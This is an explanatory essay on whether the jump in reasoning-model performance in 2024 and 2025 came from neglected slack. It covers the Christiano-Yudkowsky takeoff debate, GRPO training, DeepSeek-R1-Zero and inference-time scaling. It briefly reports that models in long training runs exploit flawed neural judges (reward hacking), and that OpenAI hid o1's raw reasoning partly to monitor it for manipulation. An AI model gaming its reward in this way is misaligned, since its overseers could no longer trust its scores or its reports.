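# Were the gains from reasoning models unused slack? Reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and the efficient-market argument, 2024 to 2025

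## The argument that visible slack is used up gradually

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. It learns to do this through training on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its method. These models did far better on competition mathematics, science questions and programming than the best chatbots of a few months earlier.

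To train a reasoning model, a developer takes a capable language model, gives it problems with known answers, has it write out many attempts at each, and adjusts it so that the kinds of writing that led to correct answers become more likely. Researchers had published the parts of this method years earlier, but the large gains began only in late 2024. By then AI was one of the best-funded and most competitive fields of research, and many people in it were looking for this sort of improvement. The gains may have been available but unused for years, they may have become available only shortly before the labs took them, or much of them may simply have come from using more computation.

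### How developers train and run a language model

Developers build these systems in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are short chunks of text, often a word or a piece of a word. The model reads text as tokens and generates them one at a time. After pretraining, it is called a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions.

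Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an output, a person or a program grades it, and the training procedure shifts the model towards outputs that get high grades. Chatbot developers first used grades based on human preferences to make the models helpful and civil. Reasoning training instead grades whether the final answer is right. The text the model writes before that answer is its chain of thought, and nobody has to grade it line by line.

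Inference means running a finished model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce its answers. Each token takes roughly the same amount of compute, so a chain of thought ten times as long takes about ten times as much. A user can also use more compute by asking for many attempts and keeping the most common answer. Both are forms of inference-time scaling, and both make progress harder to judge, since a model that scores higher after writing fifty times as much may not be worth the price to someone who pays by the token.

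Slack is the gap between what people could achieve with existing hardware, models and known methods and what they currently achieve with them. An overhang is accumulated slack that someone could use quickly.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

The best-known argument against large overhangs comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). *Takeoff speeds* addresses the broader question of whether very powerful AI would arrive through a breakthrough inside a small group (a "fast takeoff") or through an acceleration spread across a large firm or the whole economy (a "slow takeoff"). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought a slow takeoff more likely. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

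He argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so where many people are trying, someone gets the worse version working first. He also argues that the worse version is nearly as valuable. An AI slightly short of incredible intelligence would already transform the world, and the better one would arrive in a world that its predecessors had changed.

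The profit motive links the two steps. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated online, Christiano reasons that if a sum of money could train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. On this argument, smaller rewards come before a large one, and investors pursue them.

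The obvious counterexample is the human species. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and differ enormously in what they can do. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. A process can change smoothly in the quantity it optimises and abruptly in everything else. People who build AI will be optimising for usefulness, he went on, and so progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear". (Elsewhere in the essay he calls the same idea the "continuous change story", which is closer to what the argument needs.)

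Christiano's claim covers the things developers are trying to improve. If the labs of 2022 mainly wanted pleasant, cheap, quick replies, then skill at competition mathematics, like science in chimpanzee evolution, was largely not a target, and a sudden rise in it would not count much against his claim. But he also held that designers will accept higher cost or lower speed to get a very valuable ability, so the ability should appear early in a slow and expensive form. Reasoning models make this trade with long chains of thought, so on his account someone should have been using a crude version of them as soon as the gain in ability was worth the extra cost and time.

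### From usefulness to efficiency

The comparison with financial markets entered the 2021 debates as a criticism. In a September discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a fast takeoff, brought up the Chinese property company Evergrande. He had been reading about its troubles for several weeks, but related share prices were only then falling sharply. He saw no basic difference between believing that foresighted firms will invest early in weak forms of powerful AI and believing that foresighted traders will sell a doomed company's shares smoothly as the news spreads. Stock markets have far more participants than AI does, and lower barriers to entry. If prices there can swing late, he asked, why should the economic effects of AI come early and smoothly? Christiano posted figures for the whole market (down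 1.5 per cent from Friday to Tuesday, after a drift of 2.5 per cent over two weeks) and invited readers to draw their own lesson.

By November, Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing efficiency explicitly. In their exchange that month, Yudkowsky wondered whether Christiano's view allowed surprises in a field "not profitable enough right this minute for things to be efficient there". Christiano said that to sympathise with Yudkowsky's picture he would have to believe, among other things, that AI research would remain quite inefficient until a late stage.

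The word "overhang" comes from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Evolution could have left a similar gain in intelligence unused, but on Alexander's reading of Christiano, AI companies will not: if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, they will make it, so no overhangs will form.

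According to the efficient-market argument, competing, well-funded developers use up visible slack as it appears, so it rarely accumulates into a large jump. The analogy with financial markets is loose. Anyone who spots a mispriced share can trade on it within seconds, and the trade moves a public price. Exploiting a neglected training method takes a strong base model, many chips and months of engineering, and if it works, rivals may not hear of it until the product comes out. Even an efficient AI industry would therefore use up slack much more slowly and unevenly than a stock market corrects prices.

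### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky was certain that precursors would exist and that people would point to them afterwards, but he rejected the inference from similar technology to similar effects. He told Christiano that an early system with nineteen of twenty critical insights need not have 95 per cent of the later system's ability, or even a tenth of its impact. His example was Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, a nuclear pile just short of a self-sustaining reaction is almost identical to one just past it, but the two behave very differently.

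Two of Yudkowsky's examples in his discussion with Christiano resemble the case of reasoning models. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, combined many pieces that had scattered precedents. He thought the scarce ingredient was knowing how to put so many pieces together, and that only DeepMind had it. If he is right, earlier publications are little evidence of whether anyone could have achieved the result sooner.

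He also thought that people can overlook a valuable ability for a long time. His example in the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky was translation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to him to understand text well enough that the same knowledge ought to support excellent machine translation, if somebody knew how to get at it. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on translation, most of them applying existing techniques to one more language or making small modifications for a publication. "People can go on failing to notice this for arbitrarily long amounts of time," he wrote. He was claiming, three years before o1, that a base model had latent ability and that people were neglecting a way to draw it out.

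### Christiano's answers

Yudkowsky had imagined an AI system that starts working only once somebody tells its builders about one particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it does not happen at the state of the art because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". This is his most direct statement of the efficient-market argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano, and the one that reasoning models challenge most.

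Christiano did not think the jump in Go counted against his view. He argued repeatedly that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind did, and that a big jump is what one gets when a field passes from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He accepted Yudkowsky's contrast between an "innovation" and an "industry" but used it to support his own position. Innovations start small, he argued, and as they come to matter they attract money and turn into industries, where surprises shrink. In a September discussion with colleagues, he called deep learning an absolutely stereotypical case of an industry scaling up in an increasingly predictable way.

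In November Christiano narrowed the claim. He said he would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people were already making slow, steady progress, and that many people will generally be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He stressed that these statements described what is typical, so a single event to which he would have given a 10 per cent chance could not refute them. When Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge his view, Christiano named big applications of AI achieved through clever insights in uncrowded domains, but added that one would have to specify how big and how uncrowded.

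The debate began with EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. The writer Gwern Branwen put the gain at roughly fourfold over the earlier method. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which made another fourfold year unremarkable. DeepMind published a similar result almost immediately. Yudkowsky conceded the point but maintained that jerky progress also looks smooth in most weeks, and that the two views have to be judged over many cases.

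Christiano said in September that he is not at all surprised when research yields ten times what it cost in an example chosen because it worked. The same caution applies to reasoning models, which people discuss because they worked. A fair count would include the many ideas published in the same years that led to nothing, which nobody cites as overlooked opportunities.

A reader who commented on the November exchange raised a harder objection, which is that whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When a start-up beats large companies, a defender of Christiano can always say that the start-up was alone on its particular problem, so the field was uncrowded. In 1903, many people were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air flight. Christiano answered that the same complaint would apply to solar panels or semiconductors,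 where progress has mostly been gradual however one measures it. He added that a minority of progress comes from an uncrowded technology rapidly overtaking the best existing way of doing something people care about.

That is a reasonable answer about averages, but it doesn't settle individual cases. Language models were a crowded field by 2023 on any definition, though reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with long chains of thought, may not have been. Anyone who uses reasoning models as evidence for or against Christiano should decide which field is relevant by looking at evidence from before the jump, such as how many people were working in each and with how much computation.

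### Three versions of the argument

The participants often defended or attacked claims of different strength. The strong version is that if people can see an easy improvement, somebody has already made it, so no visible slack lasts. Alexander's paraphrase and Christiano's remark about low-hanging fruit both come close to this. A single well-documented case of a large gain that experts knew about and left alone for years would refute it.

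In the weak version of the argument, slack may persist, even for years, but it never grows large enough for a decisive jump, one that puts a single developer out of its rivals' reach. In the November debate, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Yudkowsky how large a jump he had in mind. Yudkowsky called a gain of roughly fourfold over two years the standard speed of software improvement, and said that one of roughly tenfold could drive the kind of jumpy history he expects. But he thought trouble was more likely to begin when some step went from impossible to merely expensive. That kind of change cannot be expressed as a multiple, and some people believe it is what happened to machine reasoning.

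Christiano's position in Christiano and Yudkowsky is mostly the conditional version, that slack disappears quickly in crowded fields where success is valuable and easy to measure. His messages put less emphasis on measurement, but his position depends on it, because developers can only compete away a gain that they can detect. He ranked fields by how competitive they were, with data-efficient Atari play at the bottom. He placed language modelling in 2021 well above that, but said it was still not very competitive, being three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. Slack that went unnoticed in 2021 is therefore only weak evidence against the conditional version, but slack that sat untouched through 2023, when the whole industry was spending freely on language models, would be much stronger evidence.

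Christiano was not certain of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### When slack counts as ignored

An old paper that contains the right idea does not show that anybody ignored anything. For that, a gain has to pass four tests.

The slack must have been *present*. The improvement must remain in a fair comparison, where the older system gets the same amount of computation and the best prompting known at the time. If most of the difference disappears, there was little slack.

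The argument requires that the slack was *visible* to people working at the time. A technique could be visible in the weak sense that people knew it existed, or in the stronger sense that they had reason to expect a large return from it. A published method that gave small gains in its first trials was visible only in the weak sense.

The method must have been *feasible with the models of the day*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. If a base model almost never produces a correct solution, there is almost nothing to reward, and the method will fail even if it is sound in principle.

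It must also have been *worth its cost*, compared with the best other use of the same resources at the prices of the time. Chips and good researchers were scarce throughout, and a laboratory that put them into a larger pretraining run instead may have judged correctly.

EfficientZero shows that a method can look neglected when it has already been tried. Its central idea was to train the program's internal model of the game against what the next frame showed. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who took part in the November debate, thought this was a very obvious thing to do. People had been talking about it around 2018, and she was puzzled that DeepMind had not tried it. A friend at DeepMind then told her that it had tested the idea before it was focusing on learning from little data, found that it did not help under those conditions, and apparently dropped it for a while. So people knew about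 the idea for about three years without knowing when it would help, and it brought no gain in the setting DeepMind first cared about. Christiano doubted that DeepMind had ever valued EfficientZero's benchmark much.

### Level shifts and slope changes

A burst of progress can shift the level of a trend or change its slope. Suppose a measure of ability rises steadily and equals a + bt at time t. A level shift adds a fixed amount J at one moment and leaves the rate b unchanged. This equals J/b years of progress at the old rate. A slope change adds nothing at first but raises the rate from b to b′, so the lead over the old trend grows every year. It overtakes a level shift of size J after J/(b′ − b) years. For example, if the level shift equals one year of progress and the slope change doubles the rate, the two are equal after one year, and the slope change then produces a growing lead.

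Christiano's arithmetic on Go, in the September discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, is an example of the first calculation. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, according to DeepMind's figures. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. He took off at least two years for the more powerful hardware used during play, made some allowance for inflated ratings, and settled on roughly ten years, twice what he had been willing to concede earlier in the conversation. The hardware deduction corrects for inference compute, and estimates of progress from reasoning models need the same correction.

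The reader who raised the problem of boundaries also suggested that new ideas tend to change the slope. The first version of a new technique is often only slightly better than what it replaces, and most of the benefit comes from years of later improvement. Christiano thought the first version is usually worse. In a small field, nobody pays attention to the new technique until it overtakes the existing one, but in a large field people see it gaining and invest well before then. If the field was efficient, money and staff should therefore have moved into reasoning training before it beat the alternatives.

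Using up an overhang of neglected gains raises the level of performance only once. A method that gives developers a productive new use for computation can keep improvement faster for as long as they keep increasing the computation they devote to it. These cases are hard to tell apart over the first year or two, because a laboratory that works through a backlog of easy gains release by release will also show faster improvement until the backlog runs out.

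## How reasoning training and inference-time scaling work

A reasoning model's benchmark score normally depends on both its training and the computation it spends on each answer, so a single score cannot show how much each contributed. DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to follow its training step by step, while OpenAI published mainly results.

### One training step

For example, the training program may give the model a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer and collect a group of separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. One may set up the right equation while another drops a minus sign. A checking program then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

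Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the procedure that DeepSeek uses to learn from these rewards, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The score is called the advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two successful chains a little more likely and those in the six failures a little less likely. It does this for many problems at once and repeats the process thousands of times.

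A correct attempt earns a larger advantage when correct attempts are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If seven had been right, each of the seven would have earned only +0.38. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will produce a success in only about 1.6 per cent of groups of sixteen, so it will rarely have a correct attempt to learn from.

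According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than older methods use, because an attempt's score depends entirely on the other attempts at the same problem. One bias in the formula is that dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.

Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average, over the group, of

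min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between two limits. Once a right attempt has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, and a matching limit applies to wrong attempts. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. For its R1 models, DeepSeek set β at just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over a whole run (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

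Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, clips its updates in the same way. It also needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This is hard to predict for a long chain of thought, because later steps may contradict earlier ones. GRPO does not use a second network. DeepSeek compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it after DeepSeek tuned that setting.

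GRPO saves memory and effort, but it does not seem to be the discovery that made reasoning training possible. When Shao and colleagues first tried it, on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions, the model's score on MATH rose modestly, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. The same formula produced much larger gains eleven months later.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which was more an experiment than a product. R1-Zero shows more about the method than R1 does because its training included little besides the step described above. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples.

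DeepSeek prompted the model only to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for following the format. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran a set of tests on code. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It also decided against using a neural network as the judge because it had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

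At every training step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, for a total of 512 attempts. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, over roughly 198 hours on 512 chips.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent at the start of training to 77.9 per cent at the end. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* released with the models gave the final figure as 71.0 per cent. With majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, R1-Zero reached 86.7 per cent.

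Comparing R1-Zero with the starting figure somewhat overstates the gain, because that figure comes from a base model not yet trained to answer questions. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, has the same base and scored 39.2 per cent. R1-Zero's score was roughly double V3's, compared with about five times the base model's.

R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during training, while on the easier levels it quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there.

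Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the cap. Accuracy and average length both jumped at that point, so some of the final score came from allowing the model to write more.

DeepSeek also counted words associated with second thoughts, such as "mistake", "however" and "check", whose frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Word counts are weak evidence of reconsideration, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. The rising accuracy on hard problems is better evidence that some of the reconsideration was real.

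R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model again and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese olympiad test (78.8 against 88.1 per cent). ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, scored R1-Zero at 14 per cent and R1 at 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The extra stages made the model more pleasant to use and more widely useful, but most of its skill at mathematics came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

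R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so R1-Zero did not necessarily learn to reason without any examples. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include the answers on purpose.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 four months before R1. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance improved with more of this training and with more time spent thinking. It called the training highly data-efficient but did not define the term. It also published benchmark scores, two plots of accuracy against compute, and a few complete chains of thought.

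OpenAI did not disclose which base model it started from, what problems it trained on, how it calculated rewards, which algorithm it used or how much computation the training took. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. OpenAI explained that it might want to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make that text presentable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

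In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on o1's reasoning. He objected that customers were paying for tokens they could not see. There could be many of these tokens, since OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 for reasoning on suitable questions and raised the output limit from GPT-4o's 16,384 tokens to 32,768 for o1-preview.

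Outsiders tried to work out the rest. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, set out four possible methods:

- collect the attempts that pass a check and train on them as ordinary text
- train a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and reward good steps
- guide the writing with a search procedure like the ones in Go programs
- splice several chains together, mistakes included, and train on the result

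Rush, a researcher whose talk the essay follows, thought some form of step-by-step scoring was most likely. According to the essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI recalled that the team was still discussing how to get o1 to correct itself and change approach when the model began doing so unprompted. A commenter warned against relying on the wording of the announcement, which OpenAI had written as marketing.

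R1-Zero was simpler than most of these guesses, since it rewards only the final result. DeepSeek had also tried step-by-step scoring and tree search. It struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an unfinished argument was on track, and the scoring models were vulnerable to reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. DeepSeek added that others might still make these approaches work. Its results show that a simple method is enough, but not which method OpenAI used.

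### Many attempts at one problem

The plainest form of inference-time scaling is to try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 0.02 looks hopeless on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, pass@k is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87.

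This formula holds for one problem at a time, and putting a test average into it gives the wrong result. Suppose a model averages 2 per cent on a test because it solves half of the problems 4 per cent of the time and never solves the others. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it will solve about 49 per cent of the test, whereas putting the 2 per cent average into the formula gives 87 per cent.

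Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, avoided this mistake by working problem by problem. They generated N attempts at each problem and counted the correct ones, c. The chance that k attempts drawn from the N include a correct one is 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k), and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 attempts to 98.44 per cent at 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, while the best system limited to one attempt fixed 43 per cent.

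Such figures only help a user who can tell which attempt is right. Tests can often do this for software, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. The MATH problems had no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and scoring by a separate trained model. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent of problems solved. The model produced at least one correct answer to nearly all of the problems, but the selection methods failed to pick one out for more than half of them.

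OpenAI met the same difficulty when it entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose among them using a learned scoring function, the public tests and tests it had written itself. It scored 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions and dropped the selection strategy, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

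A checker that makes mistakes limits accuracy, however many attempts the model makes. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains, rejecting a correct answer does little harm because the model can produce another, but accepting a wrong one ends the search. Suppose again that p is 0.02, and that the checker passes every right answer and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. About half of the answers it passes will be wrong, however many the model generates. Real checkers have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. A checker's error rates can also depend on which model writes the answers, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) recommends measuring them again whenever that model changes.

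Checking only the final answer also counts lucky guesses as correct. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A high pass@k at a very large k is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability, particularly when answers are short.

Majority voting needs no checker. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported gains from it on four language models, using 40 chains of thought per question. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting over 40 attempts raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The correct answer can win even when most attempts are wrong, for example if 30 per cent of them reach it and the rest are scattered over dozens of wrong answers.

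Voting fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 2 per cent of a model's attempts are right and 10 per cent give the same wrong answer, extra votes only make that answer more likely to win. With a perfect checker, the same model would have an 87 per cent chance of solving the problem in 100 attempts. According to a Stanford lecture (CS224R, 2026), voting raised the score of Google's Minerva model on MATH from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent, but the benefit flattens before 100 samples.

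OpenAI and DeepSeek published AIME 2024 scores for several models with one attempt and with a vote over 64:

| Model | One attempt (%) | Vote over 64 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | OpenAI |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

DeepSeek cites the small gain for GPT-4o as evidence that voting cannot make up for a lack of reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supports that claim less well, since voting raised its score by two-thirds. But even with voting, neither chatbot came near the score o1-preview achieved with a single attempt. Selecting answers with a learned scoring function works better than voting. OpenAI used one to rank 1,000 samples per problem from o1, and accuracy reached 93 per cent.

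### Longer chains of thought

When a model makes separate attempts at a problem, it cannot use one attempt to inform another, so it may repeat an approach that has already failed. Within a single chain of thought, the model generates each token with access to everything it has already written, so the text serves as working memory. It can check and correct a step, or abandon an approach and backtrack to an earlier point.

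DeepSeek gives an example from partway through R1-Zero's training. The model had to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and got an unwieldy fourth-degree equation, then stopped, wrote "wait" several times, and started again from the original equation.

Revising its work could make a model much more likely to solve a problem with many steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It will complete all ten correctly about 35 per cent of the time. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, each step is effectively 95 per cent reliable and the whole solution succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If it repairs four mistakes in five, the figure is about 82 per cent. Real errors are less uniform than this, and a model can also "correct" a step that was right, but small improvements in catching errors matter more as solutions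 get longer.

Longer outputs helped earlier chatbots much less. They could work step by step, and did better when asked to, but *o1 a technical primer* says their long outputs tended to loop or invent facts. A model that rarely detects its own errors gains little from writing more, because everything after a mistake builds on it.

Reasoning training changes this by selection. If, for example, chains that include a check of the work succeed 30 per cent of the time on some hard problem and chains without one succeed 20 per cent, the chains with a check will earn positive advantages more often, and after the update the model will check its work slightly more often. Nobody has to define what a check is or decide where one belongs. Chains also become longer wherever longer ones succeed more, which is how R1-Zero's answers could grow without any reward for length.

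The reward signal is crude because each attempt receives a single number, which the update applies to thousands of tokens. A pointless remark in a successful chain therefore becomes more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. Useful habits stand out from accidental ones only over a great many attempts. Some waste remains after training, and DeepSeek found that R1 still sometimes reasons at excessive length about simple questions.

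On the whole, though, R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. When DeepSeek tested it on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8 per cent of the set with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with 711 tokens. Choosing GPT-4o's answer by a vote over sixteen attempts raised its total to about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used, but barely improved its score.

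This result counts against the idea that R1 did better only because it wrote more. But it does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because GPT-4o and R1 came from different companies and had different base models. A cleaner test would take two models built on the same base, give only one of them reasoning training, and let both use the same number of tokens.

Longer reasoning chains and repeated attempts also work together. R1 still sometimes follows a wrong approach for a whole chain, and a fresh attempt may avoid it. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a single attempt and 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts.

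### OpenAI's two curves

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation spent on answering. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal distance multiplies the computation by the same factor, and on both the points rise fairly steadily. Over the range shown, accuracy therefore behaves roughly like

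accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from ten times as much computation. If b were 15, for example, going from 40 to 55 per cent would take ten times the computation and going on to 70 per cent would take a hundred times. The rise has to flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent.

The training curve shows how a model improves with more rounds of attempts and updates, as R1-Zero did. The inference curve shows how a trained model's accuracy changes when it gets more time to answer. Extra tokens raise accuracy only if the model has learned in training to use them to check its work and try alternatives. ARC Prize found the same logarithmic pattern when it tested o1 and its successor o3 on ARC-AGI-1, which makes it less likely that OpenAI just picked a benchmark that favored its model.

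The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, observed that the gains on the inference chart look at least as large as those on the training chart, and concluded that developers can trade one kind of computation for the other surprisingly well. OpenAI gave no amounts of computation for either axis, so the charts don't show whether a tenfold increase in training cost thousands of dollars or millions. A developer pays for training once and spreads that cost over every later question, while the extra thinking costs money each time the model answers.

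How much inference compute is worth using therefore depends on the value of the answer. *o1 a technical primer* repeats Noam Brown's rough estimate that a typical query costs about a penny, while people would spend millions of dollars to solve some problems. That leaves room for about eight tenfold increases in spending per query, though only for the few questions worth that much.

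## The view that the gains lay unused for years

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a new architecture or a search procedure. After o1 and its successor o3 appeared, some people who followed the field wondered why nobody had trained a reasoning model at scale in 2022, or at least in early 2023.

OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to turn its base models into chatbots. It could have tried a further round on mathematics and code with GPT-3, then included it in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If OpenAI was too busy, Google DeepMind could have tried it, since it had money, chips and long experience of reinforcement learning. So could several well-funded start-ups that needed a way to stand out. The idea was not secret either, since people discussed rewarding chains of thought online throughout 2022 and 2023, and some worried about what the labs might be doing with it.

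One answer is that the labs left the gains unused for years. On this view, language models had most of the necessary ability by 2022 and researchers had published every part of the method, but developers saw no need for it while bigger pretraining runs kept producing better products. If that is right, the strong version of the efficient-market argument is false and the conditional version is hard to defend. The evidence for this view is a series of papers that begins in 2021.

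### Verifiers and board games

OpenAI had built much of the machinery three years before o1. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and tested GPT-3 on them at 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and each solution was labelled right or wrong based on its final answer. A separate model, the verifier, learned from these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest.

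With a verifier, the small model did slightly better than the large model without one, so the extra work at answering time helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The large model with a verifier solved 55 per cent of the problems. OpenAI noted that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60 per cent. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results and estimated that, with fine-tuning alone, a model would need 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80 per cent.

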